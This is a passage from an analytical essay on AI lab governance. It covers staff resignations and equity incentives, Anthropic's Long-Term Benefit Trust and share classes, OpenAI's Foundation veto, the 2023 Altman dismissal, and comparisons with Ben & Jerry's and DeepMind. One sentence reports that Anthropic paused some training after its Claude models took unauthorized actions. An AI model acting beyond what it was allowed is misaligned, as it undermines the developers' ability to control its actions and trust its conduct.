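Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week with a much more specific complaint, about advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* summarizes her New York Times essay, which argued that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor" and that advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Neither company appears to have changed a policy in response to these resignations. Hitzig was asking OpenAI to give up a new source of revenue, which would cost far more than changing an exit contract.

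Tech Brew groups these exits with those of two xAI cofounders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba. But both posted friendly farewells, and their boss, Elon Musk, implied that he had pushed them out. A departure is evidence of a safety problem only if the person leaving gives a safety-related reason.

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no one else to act responsibly. According to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying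 AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake.

Coxon's warning was a prediction. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023.

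The replies from Coxon's colleagues were more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, reports that Coxon's opening message had 169 million views and that Amodei had told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

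Coxon and Amodei still disagreed about what to do. Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for slower improvement but not a halt to training in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That now looks too harsh, since Anthropic postponed its next training run two months later.

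It is just as hard to credit Coxon with the delay. When Axios published *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), a week before he quit, Anthropic had already suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after incidents involving its own models, and was repeating its call for the whole industry to slow down. The shift in policy had begun before he left, though he brought the issue more attention and may have made it easier for colleagues to speak.

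The case also shows a limit to employee voice. Staff usually argue to convince their leaders of a danger, but Anthropic's leaders were already convinced. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Employees can't remove either cause by persuading their leaders. Perhaps for this reason, the lab employees' petition of July 2026 asked the US government for help. Willison (2026) names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers, so the petition had support from senior leaders as well as staff.

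### Does equity turn staff against caution?

Staff can also use their power to push a lab toward profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure leads companies to abandon social commitments. They were concerned with public companies, which face pressure from shareholders and takeover bids. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the greater threat at AI labs comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold valuable equity and could cripple the company by leaving.

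Employees on a plain salary have reason to prefer caution, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. Shares give them a large part of the gains. AI researchers also risk less than most employees if the company fails, since other labs would hire them. The gains can be large. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, and staff could sell some of their shares at the higher price. The note's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back. But the note presents its account of what happened as speculation, and employees may also have acted out of loyalty or because they thought the board was wrong.

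One reply is that the wealthiest staff can best afford to leave. A large stake can make an employee both less likely to support caution and more able to quit over recklessness. For example, a veteran might have $20 million in vested shares and $2 million still to vest, while a newcomer has $1 million still to vest and no other savings. If a safety measure lowered the share price by 1%, the veteran would lose $220,000 and the newcomer $10,000. But if the company dropped the measure and they resigned in protest, the veteran would give up about 9% of their wealth and the newcomer all of it. OpenAI's old exit contracts made it much harder for staff like the veteran to leave, because they put vested shares at risk too.

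Coxon's case partly supports the reply. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he still held equity in OpenAI. The reply also depends on rich employees wanting to leave. People who have spent years building a lab's models and grown rich from them may sincerely believe that the world needs their lab to win.

The note suggests granting staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. It acknowledges that someone would have to measure safety, and that a board that has itself drifted toward profit would be a poor judge. Such grants also usually pay out after about three years, while some of the harm may appear much later. Labs could instead pay staff more in cash and raise the money by selling bonds that need not be repaid if the company keeps its mission, but they would have to find enough willing investors.

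### When AI does more of the research

All of this influence depends on the company needing its staff. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Suppose a walkout by 100 researchers would once have set a lab back six months, at a cost of $10 million a month. If AI systems can do 80% of those researchers' work, the same walkout would cost about $12 million instead of $60 million, and the threat of it would no longer outweigh a $50 million gain from skipping a safety test.

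For a while, automation could give a few employees more leverage. If a lab relies on 20 engineers who understand how to supervise its AI researchers, a refusal by those 20 might stop all its work, and 20 people can reach an agreement more easily than 2,000. But managers can also choose such a small group for its loyalty, or pay its members enough to stay.

Whistleblower laws and anonymous reporting channels help only if a person sees the problem. If AI systems run most of a lab's experiments, fewer employees will know that someone has skipped a test.

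## What can a mission-protecting board or trust make a developer do?

Legal rules, unlike threats to resign, keep their force when a lab needs fewer people. Founders who want to protect a mission can write rules about what directors must consider, but these have little force. They can also write rules about who chooses the directors, which can have a great deal of force, depending on who can undo those rules.

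### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. Their directors must weigh the stockholders' interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. The statute doesn't set how much each should count, so a board that cares mainly about safety and one that cares mainly about revenue can both satisfy it.

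PBC status permits leaders to favor safety but hardly ever compels them to. Suppose the directors are deciding whether to hold a model back for two months, at a cost of $2 billion. If they delay and an investor sues, they can answer that the law required them to consider the public. If they release on time and a worried stockholder sues, they can give the same answer and add that they judged the benefits worth the risk. Delaware courts accept the directors' decision about how to balance these interests if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict.

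Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company or, once its shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's stock market listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. Two percent of the company would have cost roughly $28 billion at the listing price, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A lawsuit might now be affordable for a charity that thinks Anthropic is reckless or a hedge fund that thinks it is too careful, and both would face the same lenient test.

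A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has served its public benefit. Anthropic (2026) plans to publish its *Public Benefit Report* every year. The report lists five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary from the company's trustees. Outsiders can check some of its claims, but Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment.

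Companies can also give up the status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of the stockholders. Since 2020 it has required the board to propose the change and a majority of the voting stock to approve it, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. Elon Musk's xAI started in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. The company had not announced the change, and at the time Musk was suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission.

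### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders also changed who picks the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has five seats, elects most of the board. Its power comes from the only share of Class T stock, which pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary stockholder matters but lets the trustees elect and remove those directors. Morley and colleagues described how the trust would elect one director out of five at first, then two, then three. By October 2026 it had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

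Few companies have anything like this. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the term "mission guardians" for people who can override investors for a mission and answer only to themselves. They know of only two other companies that gave guardians a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The clothing company Patagonia has an owner with a mission but no investors to override. The drug company Novo Nordisk has investors, but the aims of the foundation that controls it fit well with theirs.

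The LTBT had four trustees and one vacant seat in late October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None of them made a career in AI. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may well be good at spotting a chief executive who misleads the board, but they would need outside help to judge the quality of a test for dangerous abilities.

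Accounts of the trust's power seem to conflict. Bilanz describes it as able to block important decisions, but Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Most likely, the trust blocks decisions indirectly. Anthropic has to give the trustees advance notice of certain actions. One example, according to the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trustees can then press the directors they elected to vote against the plan, and replace any who refuse.

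This works only if the trust's directors are in the majority, and for several months of 2026 they were not. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. According to loops, the trustees had still not filled the seat in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Amodei, as chief executive, had the power to break ties. Nothing suggests he used it to defeat the trust's directors on a safety question. But the trustees went five months without making the one appointment that would have restored their majority.

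### Votes for founders, staff and the public

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) added another layer of control. The shares began trading in November 2026, and *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the IPO was the largest ever. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the sale had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Class A is one of five classes of stock.

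| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | General stockholder matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
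| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

These terms come from the filing that Anthropic made on October 26, in which it warned that details could change before the sale.

The seven founders together own about 10% of Anthropic but control 50.1% of the general vote, and selling more stock to the public can't reduce their share of the vote. The 10% is calculated from Lichtenberg's figures, which are that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company.

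Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A stake of 240 million shares was worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost its owner about $200 million. After the gift, the same fall would cost about $40 million. The founders would therefore lose less if a safety test lowered the share price, though $40 million is still a large loss. Giving the shares away also reduces their control very little, because the vote of the Class F share stays the same however few other shares they own. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, also found two irrevocable proxies that let Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

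Two rules limit the founders' power. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. A serious quarrel would therefore let ordinary investors decide general stockholder matters. The share also lapses if the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave.

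After that, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with one elected each year, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains. This slows any attempt to take over the company by winning board seats. As long as the trust elects four of the seven directors, outsiders can't win a majority. Even without the trust's special share, a hostile investor would need to win two annual elections to replace four directors.

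### Who would win a dispute over a delay?

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model, its managers plan to release it in two weeks, and somebody wants three more months of testing.

If the trustees want the delay and the managers don't, the trustees can't order it themselves and have to persuade the directors they elected. Four of the seven directors could pass a resolution to wait, and the board can replace a chief executive who ignores it. If the directors the trustees elected side with the managers, the trustees can remove them, but would then have two weeks to find four people willing to join the board of a bitterly divided company. The founders could also ask the staff to help them overrule the trust.

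The founders have an easier time if they want to delay a launch. Amodei can schedule more tests as an ordinary management decision. The trust's directors could overrule or dismiss him, and the founders' 50.1% would not prevent it, because those votes elect only a minority of the board. But the directors would have to want the launch enough to force it on a chief executive who thinks the model is unsafe, and it would be odd for a body like the trust to support that.

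Employees have no vote on the delay. Their Class E stock lets them vote only on limited matters, and stockholders of any class rarely vote on when a company releases a product. Staff who want more testing would have to argue for it, refuse to do the work or resign.

Public shareholders who want the launch to go ahead would almost certainly lose. Anthropic warns Class A holders in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote. They can still sell their shares, which gives them some influence because a falling price would hurt founders and employees, who own a great deal of stock.

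If the founders and the trustees both want to release the model, nobody else in the structure can make them wait. The share classes only determine which insiders prevail when they disagree, so they don't protect the public when the insiders agree on a mistake.

Lenders and suppliers can also apply pressure without any votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A three-month delay that pushed revenue below a target could make Google's funding harder to get. The trustees would have to take this into account, since a company that can't pay for computing power can't do much safety research.

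### What became of the kill switch

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* called the arrangement experimental and described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter call this power of the stockholders a "kill switch", and wrote in May 2026 that its full details were still not public.

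The figure most often given for the kill switch, a power to override the trustees, is 85%. It appears in a clause from an earlier version of the company's charter, which loops quotes in the newsletter post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. One route in the clause needed holders of at least 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own share. Another needed several approvals, including one from holders of at least 75% of most of the voting preferred stock, the kind that investors usually buy in a private company. But loops doubts that this clause was the failsafe Anthropic had described. After an amendment in September 2026, loops found, the charter required the trust's own consent to convert its share into ordinary stock. A power to override the trustees would therefore have to come from the separate trust agreement, which was still secret.

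Anthropic attached the trust agreement to its October filing. In May, Fried and Reiter had described a kill switch that let a large majority of stockholders overrule the trust, which reassured investors that trustees could not ruin them. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the kill switch still exists, but it now depends on those two groups, and outside investors can't use it by themselves.

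If the old 85% threshold for abolishing the trust still applied and counted the Class F votes, the founders' new 50.1% share would let them block abolition by themselves. Public investors would reach only 49.9% even if they all voted to abolish the trust. To abolish it, the founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Before the listing, any group with a little over 15% of the votes could have stopped the other stockholders from abolishing the trust.

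Giving employees a say has the advantage that they know what the company is doing, and many of them joined because of its mission. Rijo notes that staff lose their special voting stock if they go to work for a rival, so the rival can't gain votes by hiring them. But employees also own ordinary shares, which can make them impatient with a board that costs them money, and that may be one reason OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. If Anthropic's trustees ever tried to remove Amodei over a safety dispute, the founders and employees would have the power to overrule them. Those people would have worked with him for years, and their wealth would depend on the share price.

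Anthropic has also planned for the possible end of the trust's share. KSL reports that the company wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share passed to somebody with no loyalty to the mission, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit. The remaining constraint would be the balancing duty, which a determined board can satisfy while doing almost anything.

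### OpenAI's Foundation and its veto

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and that nonprofit still oversees the company. It became the OpenAI Foundation when the company restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The Foundation can appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. Its safety and security committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

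Delaware's attorney general added a condition that goes beyond ordinary PBC law. On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a two-month delay, Anthropic's directors may weigh the $2 billion against the risk, but OpenAI's may not if they accept that the question is one of safety. No other rule at either company comes as close to compelling caution, and public officials can enforce this one without owning any stock.

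OpenAI has the stronger formal protection because its committee can stop a release directly, while Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors, whom they may need to replace first.

But much the same people sat on both of OpenAI's boards. When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the for-profit company's board, though he could attend its meetings as an observer. The other three members of the four-person safety committee were company directors, and so was Altman. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not also on the company's board. Directors who have approved a launch schedule at a company board meeting are unlikely to forbid it at a Foundation meeting, whatever powers they hold there.

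The Foundation also has money at stake. It owned about 26% of the company at the time of the restructuring, a holding OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion. If a halted release lowered the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion it could have spent on its charitable work. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, because their share pays nothing.

Fried told Fortune that the veto and the attorneys general's conditions matter more than OpenAI's decision to drop "safely" from its mission statement. He was more worried about the company's plans for a stock market listing. He said OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure lowered the price investors would pay. OpenAI's investors cannot remove these protections themselves, so commercial pressure to change the structure would fall on the two attorneys general. They can refuse,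 but they are elected politicians, and their successors may think differently.

### The case for trusting the founders

Anthropic's design stops investors from rushing the founders, but it also protects the founders' decisions if they are wrong about what the mission requires. Mowshowitz gathers from the October filing that the company did not intend to slow down alone, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless AI took over more of its own development. If the founders sincerely believe that staying ahead is best for humanity, the Class F share protects that belief from public shareholders as firmly as it would protect a decision to stop. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next training run, and public shareholders had no more power over the delay than over the earlier plan.

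There is still a good argument for relying on the founders. Somebody has to decide what "the long-term benefit of humanity" requires from week to week, because no legal document can settle that in advance. Fried and Reiter point out that a company can't pay guardians for pursuing this goal, because nobody can measure how well they have done. They argue that guardians can do too much as well as too little. The usual worry is that guardians will give in to investors, but overzealous guardians can hurt both investors and their own cause, as Fried and Reiter think happened at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI in 2023. Founders who understand the technology and have a large stake in the company are less likely to make that mistake. Anthropic makes a similar case in its filing, which describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

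The realistic alternative to the Class F share may also be worse. Without it, public investors would elect three of the seven directors and decide every general vote. Most of them bought the stock to make money, and some would push for faster releases whenever a rival got ahead. The trust would still choose the majority of the board, but it would face a hostile minority and frequent stockholder resolutions. Anyone who thinks a careful company needs a few years without this pressure has a reason to prefer control by the founders over more power for public investors.

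The founders also don't have sole control, and a second group that can block a release is useful even if its judgment is no better than theirs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the founders would approve a dangerous model 20% of the time, and that the trustees and their directors would make the same mistake 20% of the time. If the two groups judged independently and either could stop the release, a dangerous model would get through only 4% of the time. But the trustees learn most of what they know from the company. If they accepted the founders' view in half the cases and judged for themselves in the rest, a dangerous model would get through 12% of the time. This suggests that the trust would gain more from its own technical advisers than from another legal power.

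The trust's control over Anthropic's board exempts the company from some Nasdaq rules, including the one that requires an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. By contrast, the board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors whom the trust elected, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

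Fried and Reiter have a broader doubt, which applies to both founders and trustees. If only one or two companies have guardians, rivals without them will rush to take whatever business those companies turn down. A trust that delays a model by three months protects the public during that time only if no other developer releases something equally dangerous.

The trustees may have spent many years agreeing with the people they were supposed to check by the time the founders' share lapses and the trust takes charge.

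## What happened when mission-protecting boards were put under pressure?

Boards that protect a company's mission rarely have to use their powers against its leaders in public. OpenAI's directors, who on paper had almost complete control of the company, did so in November 2023 when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They reinstated him five days later.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and investors could not remove them. As Fried and Reiter explain, the directors appear to have had no duty except to carry out the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board. OpenAI had told all its investors that it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation".

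The board had six members: Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day.

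Microsoft heard about the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and senior managers warned the directors that OpenAI would collapse without him. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues for a new AI research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

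The board gave in on Wednesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only director who stayed. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm had investigated the affair for the new directors.

### What the directors say they knew

Much of the inside story came out in 2026, when a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders, went to trial. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The verdict did not decide whether the board had been right about Altman.

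Fortune (2026) reported Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley told the court that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. Piedmont Exedra quotes her as having had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati similarly described Altman telling one person one thing and the next person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

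The directors had done little to check the evidence behind these views. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which covers part of Sutskever's questioning by lawyers in October 2025, shows how they gathered it. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for supporting material, he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he feared leaks. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people they named, and he could not recall any director suggesting that he do so.

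One of the memo's complaints concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo and OpenAI's internal safety board. Two years later, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through that board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had not changed his mind about Altman, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

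How much of this was about safety is debatable. When OpenAI summarized the law firm's findings in March 2024, it attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to worries about product safety. If that is right, the crisis only partly tested whether a board can defend a safety mission. But directors need to be able to believe their chief executive to judge whether a model is safe to release. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who gives it unreliable information, and may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission.

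### What the board did not control

The directors had the legal right to choose who ran OpenAI, but most of the company's value depended on employees who could quit. Nine out of ten threatened to do so. Many had valuable equity at stake, and Microsoft's offer meant they could move there together. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way".

Microsoft also supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power. Sutskever said at the trial, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted that commercial products required computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A board content to run a small research institute would have had less to fear from Microsoft, but it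 would have had no say over the most advanced models, which other people would have kept building.

The board never made a public case for dismissing Altman, and its announcement mentioned no specific incident. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to disclose. He called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city", as reported in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The directors had a reason for secrecy beforehand, since Sutskever believed that Altman would have made the discussions "disappear" if he had known of them. Their vagueness afterwards is harder to explain. According to McCauley, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup", and the board had given employees nothing to counter that claim.

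Murati might have changed their minds, because so much of the evidence came from her. But Toner said in her deposition that Murati had no interest in telling her team about her part in the decision. Toner described Murati as waiting to see which way the wind would blow and said she "didn't realize that she was the wind", as reported in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

The board also had no successor who could hold the company together, and it went through two interim chief executives in three days. That weekend it briefly discussed merging the company with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of both companies. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy with the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

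By Monday, the board could do little for safety by holding out. Destroying OpenAI would have served the mission only if the research had stopped too. Altman and most of the researchers would probably have continued it at Microsoft, whose board had no duty to put humanity first, leaving the directors with a company of about 70 people. Giving in at least kept a nonprofit in charge of the research. The directors made their worst mistakes earlier, when they could still have checked the memo, asked senior staff for their views and prepared an explanation.

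### Ben & Jerry's and its Israeli license

Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI's crisis with an earlier one at an ice cream company, and they severely criticize the directors in both. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.

When Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-seat board on which nine independent directors would choose their own successors. Those directors had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

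The two sides kept their quarrels private for about two decades. Then, in July 2021, the independent directors announced over Unilever's objections that the company would not renew the license of its Israeli manufacturer, because they did not want the ice cream sold in territory Israel had occupied since 1967. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. In June 2022, before the license expired, Unilever gave the manufacturer permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

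Unilever's stock fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company published disappointing results in the same week, so the boycott can't explain the whole drop. In a settlement with the directors, Unilever promised to buy from Palestinian almond farmers and to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, but the directors later sued, saying that it had not kept its word. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands. The new parent company introduced term limits that forced out three of the independent directors, including the chair, and the rest resigned. The former directors have challenged the changes in court.

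The directors in this case had narrower powers than OpenAI's directors, and they lost for a similar reason. They could refuse to renew a contract, but Unilever controlled the assets it covered.

### DeepMind's talks with Google

DeepMind's leaders wanted protections of this sort and never got them. They negotiated with Google for a more independent structure until Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. They got an ethics board instead, made up mostly of Google executives. A LessWrong post, *Book review*, cites Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind as saying that the cofounder Mustafa Suleyman pushed hardest for an ethics and safety board. Mallaby's book may lean toward the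 founders' side because it draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with another cofounder, Demis Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

Timing probably mattered a great deal. Ben & Jerry's wrote its independent board into the contract of sale, when it could still have refused to sell. DeepMind's leaders were bargaining seven years after their sale, with an owner that paid for their research and had little to gain by agreeing.

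Google has since tightened its connection to DeepMind. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over day-to-day control, reports directly to Google's chief executive. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared DeepMind was losing its separation from Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

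Independence would not necessarily have made DeepMind more cautious. A few months after ChatGPT became popular, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." An independent DeepMind would still have had to compete with OpenAI and find someone to pay for its computers.

### Too little or too much?

Critics usually argue that mission guardians will do too little, because the company depends on investors' money, partners' computers and staff who own shares. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor whom Fried and Reiter cite, wrote after OpenAI's crisis that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive".

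In December 2024, OpenAI's next board announced a plan to give up its own control of the company, leaving the nonprofit as only a "significant" shareholder. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its existing structure, which capped investors' profits. The nonprofit kept control only because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it.

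Fried and Reiter accept this, but argue that overzealous guardians can be "worse than useless" because nobody can stop them early when they are making a mistake. They use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will both hurt investors and defeat their own mission. They point out that at OpenAI, Altman stayed, the directors who worried about safety left, and Sutskever and Murati eventually left to found competing companies. Gioino notes that neither gave their new company mission guardians.

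The argument is convincing on Ben & Jerry's and less so on OpenAI. OpenAI's investors had a bad weekend but lost very little, since the company kept its staff and its high valuation. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, so by his account the crisis did not exactly drive him out. If the directors had done nothing, OpenAI would have kept a board that, by Toner's account, learned of a major product launch from social media. Losing such a board may not have harmed the public much. Still, Campbell worried that the new directors lacked the old ones' safety experience, which might have been useful in 2024, when the safety teams began to break up.

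| Episode | What the guardians did | Who stopped them | Which criticism fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, 2021 | Tried to end sales in occupied territory | Unilever | Too much |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Dismissed the chief executive | Staff, managers and investors | Both |
| OpenAI, 2024–25 | Proposed to give up control | Two attorneys general | Too little |
| DeepMind, to 2021 | Never got any powers | Google | Neither |
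| Anthropic, since 2023 | Have had no public clash with managers | Nobody | Unclear |

OpenAI's 2023 crisis fits both criticisms. The directors attempted far more than their resources allowed, and their failure may make their successors do too little for years. Pressure from capital and staff, which is supposed to make guardians timid, defeated the directors, and their successors almost certainly noticed. Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's current guardians to behave quietly for now, partly because engineers could take any project that the board abandons to another company.

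The two criticisms also call for opposite remedies. If guardians are likely to be reckless, investors should be able to remove them, as Anthropic's kill switch was meant to allow. Fried and Reiter recommend this but concede that it makes guardians less able to protect the public. Timid guardians would instead need their own technical staff, a guaranteed flow of information and perhaps some secure funding. OpenAI's experience supports the second remedy at least as much as the first. With two or three investigators of its own, the board could have checked Murati's account before acting on it, and might have either strengthened its case or found that it had none.

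### What so few companies can show

Two of the three companies with mission guardians that Fried and Reiter discuss broke down in public. Three companies are a very small sample, so this is only weak evidence that breakdowns are common. If each company had a 20% chance of breaking down, at least two of the three would still do so about 10% of the time.

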